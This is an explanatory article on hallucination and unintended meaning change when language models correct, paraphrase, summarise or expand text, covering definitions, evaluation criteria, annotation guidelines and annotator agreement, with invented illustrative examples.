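# Hallucination and meaning change when language models rewrite or expand text, and how to test for them

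## How a model rewrites text and how the result can go wrong

A large language model is a program that generates text in reply to a written request. Many people ask one to check the grammar of something they have written, reword it, shorten it, or turn their notes into an article. The output is usually fluent, but it can add things the writer never said, leave out things that mattered, or put the writer's view more strongly or weakly than the writer did. Researchers usually call the invented or false parts hallucinations.

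Suppose the manager of a group of clinics writes this note (an invented one):

> We tried the new booking system in two of our clinics for six weeks. Missed appointments fell a bit, perhaps because of the text reminders, but the staff at Northfield found it slow and some patients still prefers to phone.

The manager asks a model for a grammar correction, then for a summary, then for a longer version. Outputs like these would not be surprising:

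- Grammar correction: "We tried the new booking system in two of our clinics for six weeks. Missed appointments fell a bit because of the text reminders, but the staff at Northfield found it slow and some patients still prefer to phone."
- Summary: "In a six-week trial at one clinic, missed appointments fell a bit, but staff found the new booking system slow and some patients still prefer to phone."
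- Expansion: "We tried the new booking system in two of our clinics for six weeks. Missed appointments fell a bit, perhaps because of the text reminders, which go out 48 hours before each visit. The staff at Northfield found the system slow, however, and some patients still prefer to phone."

The correction fixes "prefers" but drops "perhaps", which turns the manager's guess into an explanation. The summary reduces two clinics to one. The expansion adds a figure, 48 hours, that the manager never gave. The figure might be right, but nothing in the note confirms it or rules it out.

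Real edits go wrong in much the same way. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had three commercial models revise 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students had written in 2021, before the release of ChatGPT. One student had argued that the perks "do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that "perhaps America is not ready". Claude Haiku, told to edit only the grammar, wrote that the drawbacks "do not outweigh the benefits". The edit reversed the comparison and dropped "perhaps", and the sentence still concludes that America is not ready, which no longer follows. The researchers chose this example to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how often such errors occur. The model was also given an expert's comments on the essay, which may have led it to change more than the grammar.

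### How a model writes

A model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it takes in everything so far (the request, the user's text, and whatever output already exists) and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program running the model picks one, adds it to the end, and repeats the step. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, write this as a product. If c is the request together with the user's text, and y₁ to yₙ are the output tokens, then

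P(y₁ … yₙ | c) = P(y₁ | c) × P(y₂ | c, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | c, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

The program can always pick the most probable token, or it can draw one at random according to the probabilities. A setting called temperature, t, adjusts those probabilities before the draw. Each token has a raw score u, and its probability is exp(u/t) divided by the sum of that quantity over all tokens. In a made-up example, if the only possible tokens after "fell a bit" are "because", with a score of 2, and "perhaps", with a score of 1, then at t = 1 "because" gets 73% and "perhaps" 27%. At t = 0.5 the split is 88% to 12%. A low temperature therefore makes the output more predictable but not necessarily closer to the user's text, and in this example it makes the loss of "perhaps" more likely.

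Holtzman and colleagues also proposed nucleus sampling, a now common rule that keeps only the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen threshold. Discarding the many unlikely tokens removes much of the gibberish, but neither temperature nor nucleus sampling compares a candidate token with the user's text. The text has its effect earlier, when the model computes the probabilities, and its influence competes with that of everything the model learned in training.

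A summary from 2020 shows both influences in a single sentence. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) compares several systems' summaries of a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith winning the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. The article did not give the year of the election. A version of GPT-2 (an early OpenAI model) that the researchers had trained further on news summaries added "2016", which was correct. In the same sentence, it called the candidate "Zac Goldwin" and said he was seeking the Labour nomination. The model produced the correct year and the non-existent politician by the same procedure, and a reader cannot tell from the sentence alone which detail is correct.

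When a model rewrites a text, it generates every sentence again, token by token, even those it leaves unchanged. Nothing in the procedure copies the user's text or locks any part of it. The model usually reproduces the original wording where no change is needed, because after a long run of copied words the next original word tends to get a very high probability, but this isn't guaranteed. In *HyperEdit*, Zeng, Cao and colleagues (2025) say that models alter passages they should have kept because they treat editing as ordinary text generation. In *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning*, Ziegenbein, Stahl and Wachsmuth (2026) compared human and model edits of arguments. They found that models often scatter many edits through a text and noticeably change its meaning, while people tend to make self-contained edits that preserve it.

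Other designs do lock the text. Some grammar-correction systems only tag the faulty words and apply a change to each. In *Reviser*, Diab (2026) trained small models that edit a draft by moving a cursor and inserting or deleting text, so any word the cursor never touches stays the same. If the draft needs no change, the model outputs only "stop". The model can still choose to change a word it should have left alone. Compared with an ordinary rewriting model of the same size and training data, the cursor model scored better on a standard measure of edit quality and needed a third of the steps, but the ordinary model was better at correcting grammar and at leaving correct text alone. These models had at most 300 million parameters, very few by current standards, so the comparison may not carry over to commercial systems.

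Systems that copy words from the source can also add unsupported content. Maynez and colleagues tested one with a built-in mechanism for copying words from the article. It added less outside material than the other systems, but 75.3% of its summaries still contained something the article did not support. For example, it could copy a name correctly but attach the wrong fact to it.

### The basic terms

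The *source* is the text that the user gives the model to work on, here the manager's note. A *claim* is a statement in the output that a reader can judge true, false or undecidable on its own, such as "the trial lasted six weeks". Text A *entails* text B if anyone who accepts A must also accept B. For example, "we tried it for six weeks" entails "we tried it for more than a month" but not "the trial went well".

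*Faithfulness* is agreement between the output and the source, and *factuality* is agreement between the output and the real world. An output can have one without the other when the source contains a mistake. If the manager misremembered and the trial really lasted five weeks, a summary with "six weeks" is faithful but not factual, and a summary with "five weeks" is factual but not faithful.

From here on, a *hallucination* is a statement in the output that is false or unsupported by the standard set for the task, which may be the source, the world or both. An *intrinsic* hallucination contradicts the source, like "one clinic" in the summary above. An *extrinsic* hallucination adds something that can't be confirmed or refuted from the source, like "48 hours". The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) gives a translation example of the extrinsic kind, in which the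 output includes "happily" and "with his friend" although nothing in the original sentence corresponds to either.

Papers differ on which errors count as intrinsic and which as extrinsic. Maynez and colleagues call an error intrinsic when it misuses material from the source, even if it does not flatly contradict the source. *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (Gogoulou, Zahra and colleagues, 2025) counts any output that the source does not entail. In its example, the source is "it is cold and wet", and "it is cold and windy" is an intrinsic hallucination. The source does not rule out wind, so the error would be extrinsic under a stricter definition.

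In their example, "It is cold" passes the test because the source entails it, even though it omits the rain. *Meaning change* is a wider term that includes such errors. It covers any difference between what the source and the output convey that the user did not ask for, including omissions and shifts of stance, emphasis or certainty. The lost "perhaps" in the grammar correction is a change of certainty. It is arguably also a hallucination, since the note does not entail that the reminders caused the fall, but a reader checking only for invented facts could easily miss it.

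### From constrained to open-ended requests

Whether an addition is an error depends heavily on what the user asked for. Holtzman and colleagues separate "directed" generation, where the output is a constrained transformation of the input (such as translation or summarisation), from "open-ended" generation, where many things could plausibly come next (such as continuing a story). They note that some tasks fall in between. For rewriting, it seems most useful to treat the two as ends of a scale. A *constrained request* has few acceptable outputs, and the source largely fixes them, while an *open-ended request* has many and requires the model to supply content of its own.

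| Request | What the source fixes | What the model supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar correction | Nearly every word | Repairs to errors |
| Paraphrase | All of the content | New wording |
| Simplification | The main content | Easier wording, some cuts, sometimes explanations |
| Summary | The stock of content to draw on | Selection and compression |
| Completion | The opening and the topic | The rest of the text |
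| Expansion | The main points | Detail, examples, links between points |

The order in the middle of the scale is rough because it isn't obvious whether a paraphrase or a summary gives the model more freedom. A paraphrase must keep all the content but may reword it, while a summary may reuse the original phrases but must leave out most of the content. One kind of request can also cover a range of the scale. For example, a user who types "fix this" might want minimal-edit correction, which makes only the changes needed for an error-free text, or fluency-edit correction, which also tries to make the text read naturally. *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction* (2025) describes these as the two established directions in grammar correction research.

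People make requests from all along this range. Abdulhai and colleagues observed how participants in a writing study used a model. Some wanted ideas or a review of a draft, while others had it expand their text, finish an essay from its first paragraph, or write the whole thing. The researchers used these observations to define five kinds of revision request: grammar, minimal, general, completion and expansion. In their measurements, the essays moved furthest from the original drafts under the completion and expansion requests, but they also moved noticeably under the grammar and minimal requests.

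That result is based on the distance between embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate model assigns to texts so that texts with similar content get similar numbers. An expanded essay should be some distance from its draft because the user asked for more material, so the measure mixes changes the user wanted with changes they did not. The shift under the grammar request is better evidence of unwanted change, because a user who asks for grammar fixes wants almost no change in content.

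The more open-ended the task, the harder it is to say what counts as an unsupported addition. Maynez and colleagues remark that open-ended generation requires a model to hallucinate text, that is, to produce content that is not in the input. If the manager asks for a full article, the model is expected to add something about how text reminders work. The "48 hours" is a problem because it is a specific claim about the manager's own clinics, which the manager will appear to have made.

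### How the word "hallucination" widened

In research on generated text, "hallucination" first referred to errors much more severe than a lost "perhaps". Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues (2018), in *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, used it for translations "completely untethered from the source material", which small changes to an input sentence could trigger. (Some later papers cite this work under the name of Katherine Lee, another of its authors, and give the year as 2018 or 2019.) *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection* (2023) still concentrates on this severe form, in which a major part of the output is unfaithful to the input and a reader who knows both languages would spot the error at once.

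Maynez and colleagues count a summary as hallucinated if any span of it, even a single word, lacks support in the document, whether or not it is true. They had three annotators check summaries of 500 BBC articles. Depending on the system, between 73.1% and 79.3% of the model summaries contained at least one word that all three marked as hallucinated. The systems date from 2017 to 2020, so these rates are no guide to current models. The result for the human summaries is more lasting. BBC journalists had written them as introductions to their own articles, and 76.9% also counted as hallucinated because the journalists included things they knew that the article did not spell out. The faithfulness measure alone therefore does not favor the journalists over the models, even though the researchers presumed the human additions to be true and found over 90% of the models' extrinsic hallucinations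 to be wrong.

After chatbots arrived, often working without a source text, "hallucination" came to cover falsehood in general. In 2023 the Cambridge Dictionary added a sense in which an AI that hallucinates "produces false information" (University of Cambridge, 2023), with no mention of a source text. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) describes the existing literature as applying the term to any factually incorrect or nonsensical text from a model. Some authors also include outputs that conflict with the user's instructions or with logic.

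The older senses of "hallucination" are still in use alongside each other. Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2024), in *AI Hallucinations*, searched fourteen databases for definitions and found no consistent use. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, audited papers from five major conferences with "hallucination" in the title. Only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error, the definition Kim and colleagues favour. They also surveyed 24 of the papers' first authors. All but one agreed that researchers should distinguish hallucination from cases where a model openly expresses doubt, but only four said their own work had done so. The survey is small, but it suggests that even researchers who accept the distinction often don't apply it.

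Two people testing a rewriting system can look at the same output and disagree about whether it contains an error. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, imagine a model that receives a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and then answers that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher would mark this answer as a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher on general question answering would mark it as correct. Liu and colleagues also ask what a claim to "reduce hallucinations by 40%" could mean when the standard is unstated. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, make the same complaint about automatic hallucination detectors, whose scores are often not comparable, even when they have the same name, because the tests behind them define and count errors differently.

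Public facts are the wrong standard for checking the rewritten clinic note. A detector that used only them would probably miss all three errors, because no public record shows how many clinics took part, when the reminders go out or why missed appointments fell. If the manager's note had contained a well-known falsehood, the detector would also have flagged a faithful rewrite for repeating it.

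## Deciding what counts as an error

The same rewrite can be correct by one standard and wrong by another, so a tester has to choose the standard before counting anything. Liu and colleagues, who published their definition in December 2025 and revised it in June 2026, divide the choice into four parts:

- The *reference world* is whatever settles what is true for the task. It can be a document, a database, the position in a chess game or the real world.
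- The *view function* specifies how much of that world the model can see.
- The *conflict policy* specifies which information wins when two pieces of it disagree.
- The *truth function* takes one claim from the output and returns true, false or unknown, given the reference world and the conflict policy.

On their definition, an output contains a hallucination if and only if the truth function returns false for at least one of its claims. If C(y) is the set of claims in output y, and T(x, c) is the verdict on claim c for input x, the condition is

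T(x, c) = false for some c in C(y)

Their first worked example is a summary of a news article about a company called TechCorp. The article reports that quarterly revenue was $2.1 billion, below the $2.3 billion analysts had expected, that the chief executive blamed supply problems in Southeast Asia, and that the shares fell 8%. The summary gives the right revenue but says that the company beat expectations and that the chief executive praised its strong performance. The article is the reference world, the model can see all of it, and under the conflict policy no outside knowledge can override it. The truth function returns true for the revenue and false for the other two claims. Either false claim alone would make the summary a hallucination.

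In the Sherlock Holmes case, the same output from the same input can be true or false, depending on the reference world. The claim that Holmes has no real address is false if the passage about Baker Street is the reference, but true if the real world is the reference and overrides the passage.

For a rewriting tool, the reference world is normally the source, read together with the user's request. The conflict policy matters when the user's materials disagree. Suppose a report mentions 40 patients but its attached table lists 38. The tool should leave "40" alone, perhaps with a comment, if the policy treats the text as authoritative, and change it to "38" if the policy treats the table as authoritative. A tester has to pick a policy before calling either behaviour wrong.

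The view function doesn't affect whether a claim is true, but it helps explain why a model got the claim wrong. Suppose the software cuts off the last page of a long report, where the side effects are listed, and the model writes in its summary that there were none. The claim is still false, but the fix is to send the model the whole report.

The framework is easiest to apply when a computer can track the whole reference world. *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) applies it to simple grid-based games, chess and command-line tasks, where software can label every answer without human help. No software has a complete record of what the author of a note meant, so people have to judge at least some of the rewrites, and they need a definition they can all apply in the same way.

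### What a count of false claims misses

The TechCorp summary also leaves out the 8% fall in the share price. This omission is not a hallucination, because the definition covers only the claims that an output makes. Changes of emphasis don't count either, since a summary could devote three sentences to the revenue and half a sentence to the missed target without making a false claim.

Some authors count omissions as hallucinations. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025), for example, classifies a model's omission of a document's crucial details as intrinsic hallucination. Applying this definition requires someone to decide which details are crucial. It seems cleaner to treat omission as a separate kind of meaning change, with its own measurements.

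A claim judged unknown does not by itself count as a hallucination either. In another of Liu and colleagues' examples, a model gives the population of Freedonia, the invented country in a Marx Brothers film. The retrieved document neither confirms nor contradicts the figure, so the verdict is unknown. The "48 hours" added to the clinic manager's note would get the same verdict, which is too lenient for a rewriting tool.

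A tester could close this gap by counting anything absent from the source as false, but that rule, taken literally, would also make a correct definition of "quarterly revenue" false. Liu and colleagues come close to this rule in the TechCorp example, where they describe the article as a "complete and authoritative" account of the events. The tester needs separate rules for unsupported claims and false ones.

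### Three criteria for a rewrite

Researchers and testers use three main criteria, which differ in how they treat losses and additions.

*One-way entailment* requires the source to entail the output. Gogoulou and colleagues used it for their paraphrase test, so "it is cold" passes as a paraphrase of "it is cold and wet". In their instructions to annotators, they list only "minor details" as acceptable losses, but their example allows a larger omission. For a source saying that Stockholm is the capital of Sweden and lies on the east coast, they accept a paraphrase that mentions only the coast.

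*Two-way entailment* also requires the output to entail the source, so the output can't omit any of the source's meaning. This is closer to the usual meaning of "paraphrase". *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026), for instance, defines paraphrases as units of language that "carry the same meaning", possibly in different words and structures.

*Entailment plus true additions* applies one-way entailment to everything that restates the source, but also accepts new claims if a checker can confirm that they are true and the request calls for them. For example, it accepts correct definitions when the user asks for a text to be explained to a lay reader, but not when the user asks for its commas to be fixed.

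To show how much these differ, the table gives five invented rewrites of the sentence "In our trial of 40 patients, the drug may have reduced pain in some." The last column applies Liu and colleagues' definition with the source as the only reference world.

| Rewrite | One-way entailment | Two-way entailment | Entailment plus true additions | No false claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge removed: "In our trial of 40 patients, the drug reduced pain in some." | Error | Error | Error | Passes |
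| Scope widened: "In our trial of 40 patients, the drug may have reduced pain in most." | Error | Error | Error | Passes |
| Sample size dropped: "In our trial, the drug may have reduced pain in some patients." | Passes | Error | Passes | Passes |
| True addition: the original, then "Trials usually measure pain by asking patients to rate it." | Error | Error | Passes if the request calls for background | Passes |
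| Invented addition: "In our 12-week trial of 40 patients, the drug may have reduced pain in some." | Error | Error | Error | Passes |

All five changes pass in the last column because none contradicts the source. A drug that "may have" reduced pain may in fact have done so, and "some" does not strictly exclude "most", although many readers would assume it does. The 12 weeks could also be correct. A tool that made all five changes would therefore get a perfect score under a definition that counts only contradictions.

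Two-way entailment flags everything in the table, including the added sentence about pain ratings, which is true and mostly harmless. A reader may still infer from it that this trial used patients' ratings, which the source does not mention. One-way entailment misses the lost sample size, which matters to a reader deciding how much weight to give the trial.

A small change to a criterion can make it miss the errors it was meant to catch. *BALAR* (2026) uses a judge model (a language model that grades outputs) to test whether two answers entail each other. A looser version of the test accepts a pair if at least one answer entails the other and neither contradicts the other. This version is meant for tasks where the answer is a hidden explanation, because one-way entailment there often means that a correct answer omitted something minor. But it can also mean that the answer added something.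 All five rewrites would pass the looser test, since each one either entails its source or is entailed by it.

The wording of the criterion also matters when a model applies it. *PARAPHRASUS* (Michail, Clematide and Opitz, 2024) tested a small Llama 3 model on sentence pairs from several collections. When asked whether the sentences were "paraphrases", the model rejected 11.8% of true paraphrases on average and accepted 9.3% of pairs that were not paraphrases. When asked whether they were "semantically equivalent", it rejected 41.0% and accepted 1.2%. Changing "paraphrases" to "semantically equivalent" in the question therefore sets, in effect, a stricter standard.

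No single criterion suits every request:

| Request | Most suitable criterion | What needs extra care |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | Two-way entailment | Sentences so garbled that the intended meaning is a guess |
| Paraphrase | Two-way entailment, or one-way if the user accepts small losses | What counts as a small loss |
| Summary | One-way entailment | Important points left out |
| Simplification | Entailment plus true additions, limited to explanations | Whether the explanation is right, and whether easier wording is also stronger |
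| Expansion | Entailment plus true additions | Invented details about the user's own work |

A summary cannot meet two-way entailment, because it has to leave things out. A simplification often can't meet even one-way entailment. In *PlainQAFact* (You and Guo, 2025), annotators with biomedical degrees examined 200 plain-language summaries that scientists had written of their own medical abstracts. Of the 2,740 sentences, 44% were explanations, such as background or definitions, rather than simplifications of the abstract. The annotators could not match about two-thirds of those explanations to anything in the abstract. A one-way entailment test would therefore mark about 29% of all the sentences as errors, although You and Guo assumed they were true because the scientists had written both texts.

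### Is a true addition an error?

Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, show how much can turn on this question. They studied short factual questions that came with reference answers, and wrote out two rules for marking a model's answer. If R is the reference answer and c is a claim in the model's answer, then

- by *reference faithfulness*, the answer is a hallucination if R fails to support some c;
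- by *factual correctness*, it is a hallucination if R contradicts some c, or if some c is a specific, checkable detail that is false.

The two rules give the same result for a plain correct answer, a wrong answer, and a correct answer with a false detail attached, such as "Paris, founded in 1887". They differ when the extra detail is true. If the reference answer for the colour of a clear sky is "blue", the faithfulness rule counts an answer that adds "cerulean" as a hallucination, while the other rule counts it as correct.

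Valjakka and colleagues had a person label 900 answers for factual correctness and compared the labels with those of seven judge models. Of the 300 answers from one small model, Mistral-7B, the person judged 147 to be free of hallucinations. GPT-5.4 flagged 144 of those 147 when its instructions defined a hallucination as anything the reference did not support, and 40 when they separated "absent" from "contradicted". Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 28 and 24 under the same two sets of instructions. The researchers did not establish the reason, but GPT-5.4 seems to have applied the stricter definition literally, while Claude perhaps accepted true details that the reference lacked.

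They also removed the extra material from answers and ran the faithfulness instructions again. The share of correct answers flagged as hallucinated fell from 52.9% to 23.2%, which is good evidence that the additions caused many of the flags. The effect may be smaller when a model works from a full document, because the references here were very short and left out most true details.

Summaries can also contain true additions. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) uses the label "Out-Dependent" for sentences that follow from the document only when combined with outside knowledge. In one example, an article mentions that the golfer Jack Nicklaus collected his sixth green jacket, and the summary says he won the Masters Tournament six times. This is correct, but confirming it requires knowing that Masters winners receive a green jacket. About 9% of the 2,044 labelled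 summary sentences were Out-Dependent. For GPT-5, about 6% of sentences were unfaithful and another 16% were either Out-Dependent or ambiguous, so its error rate is about 6% if only unfaithful sentences count as errors and about 22% if all three categories do.

The definition of an error can also change how models rank. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) labelled summaries from ten models and kept a "benign" category for additions that a reader would accept because general knowledge, common sense or logic supports them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked fourth when only clearly unwanted hallucinations counted (49% of its summaries had them), but tied for seventh when questionable and benign ones counted too (84%). These percentages are far higher than in ordinary use because the study deliberately used summaries on which automatic detectors disagreed.

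In rewriting tasks, whether a true addition counts as an error should depend on what the user requested. In a correction or a paraphrase, it is an error because the user asked for the same content. In a simplification or an expansion, adding general background is part of the task. But details the user didn't supply about their own trial, clinic or opinions are still errors, even if the model guesses correctly, because the model has no way of knowing them and the user never claimed them. It makes sense to record true additions under a separate label in every case, so that someone who prefers another rule can recalculate the error rate.

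### Turning a criterion into guidelines

A criterion such as "the source must entail the output" leaves annotators (the people who label the outputs) with many decisions. Written guidelines should settle as many of these as possible before labelling begins.

One decision is how much text to judge at a time. Under a strict rule, one unfaithful sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful, but people who give one verdict on a whole summary don't seem to follow that rule. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, had five judge models rate each sentence of summaries that people had already labelled as a whole. On two of four collections, the average sentence rating matched the human labels better than the lowest rating did for all five judges. On the other two, this held for three of the five. Annotators apparently tend to pass a summary that is mostly right. Zhang and colleagues found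 a similar pattern inside sentences, which is a reason to judge individual claims. To find omissions, the annotator instead checks whether each claim in the source appears in the output.

Testers need a severity scale and a rule for combining labels. Bao and colleagues ranked their labels from consistent through benign and questionable to unwanted, and gave each summary the worst label any part of it received. That scale mixes how sure the annotator is with how bad the error is. A tester may prefer to separate the two and grade severity by consequence. For example, dropping "may" from the trial sentence is serious if doctors will read it, because they could draw a different conclusion about the drug.

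Annotators also need a label for cases they cannot decide, preferably with a reason. Ding and colleagues use "Ambiguous" only when a sentence or its source has several readings that lead to different labels. In one example, a summary says a factory "was relocated from Xiamen due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007". The document supports this if 2007 is the date of the protests, but not if it is the date of the move. This differs from a claim that has one clear meaning but no available evidence. Without an "undecidable" label, such cases get the default label. Michail and colleagues had two people label 338 pairs of very similar sentences, and the two disagreed on 56. They could not settle 13 of these even after discussion, so they labelled them as non-paraphrases because it is easier to argue that two sentences differ than that they don't.

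Hedges cause trouble when an annotator or a program splits the output into claims. Liu and colleagues warn against treating "X is true" and "X is likely true" as the same claim. They also exclude most hedged claims from their definition, but include those precise enough to be wrong, such as "X is 70% likely". Under a guideline for rewriting, annotators can compare the strength of the wording with the source's without deciding whether a hedge is justified. Ding and colleagues instruct their judge models to do this, accepting wording weaker than the document's and counting stronger wording as fabricated. Under two-way entailment, weaker wording would be an error too.

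Some guidelines treat a false statement more leniently if it is hedged. *Halluscoring 2026* (2026) classes a wrong answer as an ordinary error, not a hallucination, if the model expressed uncertainty. That may be reasonable for a chatbot answering questions, but in a rewrite, "the trial probably lasted 12 weeks" would still add an unsupported claim to the user's text, and readers will attribute the hedge to the user.

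If the user wrote an opinion, such as "I found the trial badly run", the annotator should check that the output keeps the same opinion, at the same strength, and attributes it to the same person. The annotator usually doesn't need to judge whether the opinion is true. Ding and colleagues use a related convention for quoted material, where a summary may confidently repeat what a named source says but has to keep the uncertainty when the source is anonymous.

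A short set of guidelines for rewriting might look like this:

1. Split the output into claims. Keep every hedge, number and attribution with its claim.
2. Decide whether each claim restates something in the source or adds something new.
3. Mark a restatement as an error if it is stronger or wider than the source, or contradicts it. For corrections and strict paraphrases, mark weaker or narrower restatements too.
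4. Mark an addition as an error if the request did not call for it, if it is false, or if it concerns the user's own affairs and the source does not contain it. Label the true ones separately.
5. Use "undecidable" if two reasonable readings give different verdicts, or if you can find no evidence about a general claim. Note which of these applies.
6. Go through the source and list any claims that the output has lost.
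7. Give each error a severity and a one-line reason.

Step 2 is harder than it looks. The annotators in You and Guo's study had to make much the same distinction, between simplifying the abstract and explaining something new. Their agreement was only 0.43, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

### What agreement between annotators reveals

The usual check on guidelines is to have two or more people label the same outputs independently and measure how far they agree. Raw percentages flatter the result, because if most outputs are fine, two people who label nearly everything "fine" will agree most of the time. *Krippendorff's alpha* corrects for this:

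α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Suppose two annotators label 20 rewrites. They agree that 15 are fine and that 2 contain an error, and they disagree on 3, so the observed disagreement is 3/20, or 0.15. Their 40 labels are 33 "fine" and 7 "error", so two labels drawn at random would differ with probability (2 × 33 × 7) ÷ (40 × 39), or about 0.30. Alpha is then 1 − 0.15/0.30, or roughly 0.5, although the annotators agreed on 85% of the rewrites. Alpha also works with more than two annotators and with missing labels, and it can count a disagreement between neighbouring severity grades as smaller than one between the extremes. Cohen's kappa (for two annotators) and Fleiss' kappa (for more) correct for chance in a similar way. You and Guo's 0.43 is a Cohen's kappa.

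In Bao and colleagues' study, annotators agreed less when borderline cases were included. At least two of the 11 annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, labelled each summary. Agreement (alpha) was 0.748 on the clear categories, "consistent" and "unwanted". It fell to 0.679 when benign additions counted as consistent, and to 0.58 when "questionable" became a third category. The annotators had discussed their differences before these figures were calculated. In the first round, when they worked independently, alpha was sometimes as low as 0.

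Bao and colleagues conclude that borderline hallucinations are highly subjective. Ding and colleagues, who reused many of the same documents, blame the category definitions, at least partly. In one example, an article reports that five holes-in-one in a single day equalled a record from 2002, and a summary credits the record to one golfer who hit two of them. Of four annotators, one had called this benign and two questionable. Ding and colleagues label it fabricated because the record was for the day's total, not for one golfer. In this case, the annotators seem to have been unsure about a plain factual error.

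A low agreement score can therefore have several causes. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) lists unclear tasks, texts with more than one valid interpretation and inconsistent annotators. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.46 for labelling answers as supported or unfaithful, and attributes this to the difficulty and ambiguity of the material. In other cases, one annotator has missed an error. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), adjudicators settled disagreements between existing human labels and language models, mostly in the models' favour, especially when a model gave detailed reasons and pointed to the relevant passage. But detailed reasons can persuade even when they are wrong, so this doesn't prove the original labels were mistaken.

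Gogoulou and colleagues reached an alpha of 0.90 in English and 0.88 in Swedish with guidelines of under a page, but they annotated the data themselves and already shared an understanding of the task. Because they only checked entailment in one direction, they also didn't have to decide whether lost details were errors. High agreement shows that people can apply a rule consistently. As Valjakka and colleagues point out, it doesn't show that the rule measures what the tester wanted to know. For example, annotators could all agree that the trial sentence is fine without its "40", even though a doctor might object.

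A tester can learn more from the individual disagreements than from the agreement score. If annotators split over the sentence about pain ratings, the guidelines probably don't make clear whether the request called for background. If they split over the missing "may", the tester should ask whoever accepted it why. An annotator who noticed the change but thought it harmless needs a clearer rule about hedges, while one who missed it needs smaller units of text to judge or more time.

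## Choosing test requests, and why open-ended ones produce more errors

A tester will probably find few errors by trying only grammar corrections and many by trying only expansions. Cossio repeats the common advice that clearer, more restrictive prompts reduce hallucinations, and open-ended requests are also thought to increase them. This belief combines three separate claims. Open-ended outputs may contain more errors per output, perhaps only because they are longer. They may contain more errors per claim. Or their errors may be harder to label, so that two annotators find different numbers in the same text. Which claim is true matters because asking for less text would reduce the errors per output but might not reduce the errors per claim.

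### More claims, more chances of an error

Suppose each claim in an output has the same probability p of being wrong, and the errors are independent. The chance that an output with n claims contains at least one error is

P(at least one error) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each claim has a 1% chance of being wrong, a corrected note with five claims has a 4.9% chance of containing an error, and an article with sixty claims has a 45% chance. The claims are equally reliable in both, but a tester who reports only the share of outputs with an error will conclude that the article request is about nine times worse.

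Real errors are not independent, partly because some texts are harder than others. If the model makes no errors on half of the articles and has a 2% chance of error on each claim in the other half, the average error rate is still 1%, but only 35% of the sixty-claim articles contain an error. With an average of 1%, the share of articles containing an error can range from 1% (if all sixty claims go wrong together) to 60% (if no article has more than one error).

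Errors seem to cluster. Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, asked 16 small models 3,000 factual questions, one at a time and in groups of five on the same topic. Within the grouped answers, accuracy fell from 45% to 24% after three wrong answers in a row, and rose from 30% to 57% after four right ones. Half of the topics came from Wikipedia's most-viewed pages and half from its least-viewed, so these runs may simply reflect how hard each topic was. Either way, the formula can't reliably convert an error rate per claim into one per output, so a tester should measure both.

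Answer length can also distort comparisons of style. In one experiment in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), a system that answered from retrieved documents got better faithfulness scores when its instructions asked for concise answers. When the researchers removed the part of each score that answer length predicted, the order reversed, and verbose answers scored 0.824, neutral ones 0.791 and concise ones 0.714. This adjustment is rough, because there were only 50 answers per style and the style largely determines the length. The result doesn't prove that verbose answers are more faithful, but it is a good reason to set a fixed answer length before running a test.

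### Filling gaps in the source

When a request calls for content that the source lacks, the model generates it from patterns in its training data. If many web pages about clinics mention reminders sent 48 hours ahead, the model is likely to add "which go out 48 hours before each visit", whatever the manager's clinics do.

Luo, Harandizadeh and colleagues (2026), in *From Generation to Collaboration*, came close to testing this directly. They had models make 163 replies that physicians had sent to patients after prostate surgery more empathetic while keeping the medical content. A checking model split both versions into medical facts, ignoring expressions of sympathy, and tested whether each version supported the other's facts. *Precision* is the share of facts in the edited reply that the original supports, and *recall* is the share of facts in the original that the edited reply supports.

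The researchers used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the editor and changed only the strength of the request, from "empathic" to "high empathic" to "extreme empathic". Precision fell from 0.91 to 0.80 and then 0.78, while recall stayed stable. The ratio of edited facts to original facts rose from 1.45 to 2.41. Precision is a share of the claims, so the extra length alone can't explain the fall. This is controlled evidence that stronger requests produce more errors per claim. However, asking for extreme empathy is not quite the same as giving the model more freedom, the same model did the editing and the checking, and an unsupported fact may still be true.

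Two urologists also read 163 edits that a small Llama model had made under the ordinary request and found problems in 32. The most common were unprompted recommendations for follow-up (13) and clinical assumptions or inaccuracies (11). Another edit added that a seat with more cushioning could help, sensible advice that the physician had not given.

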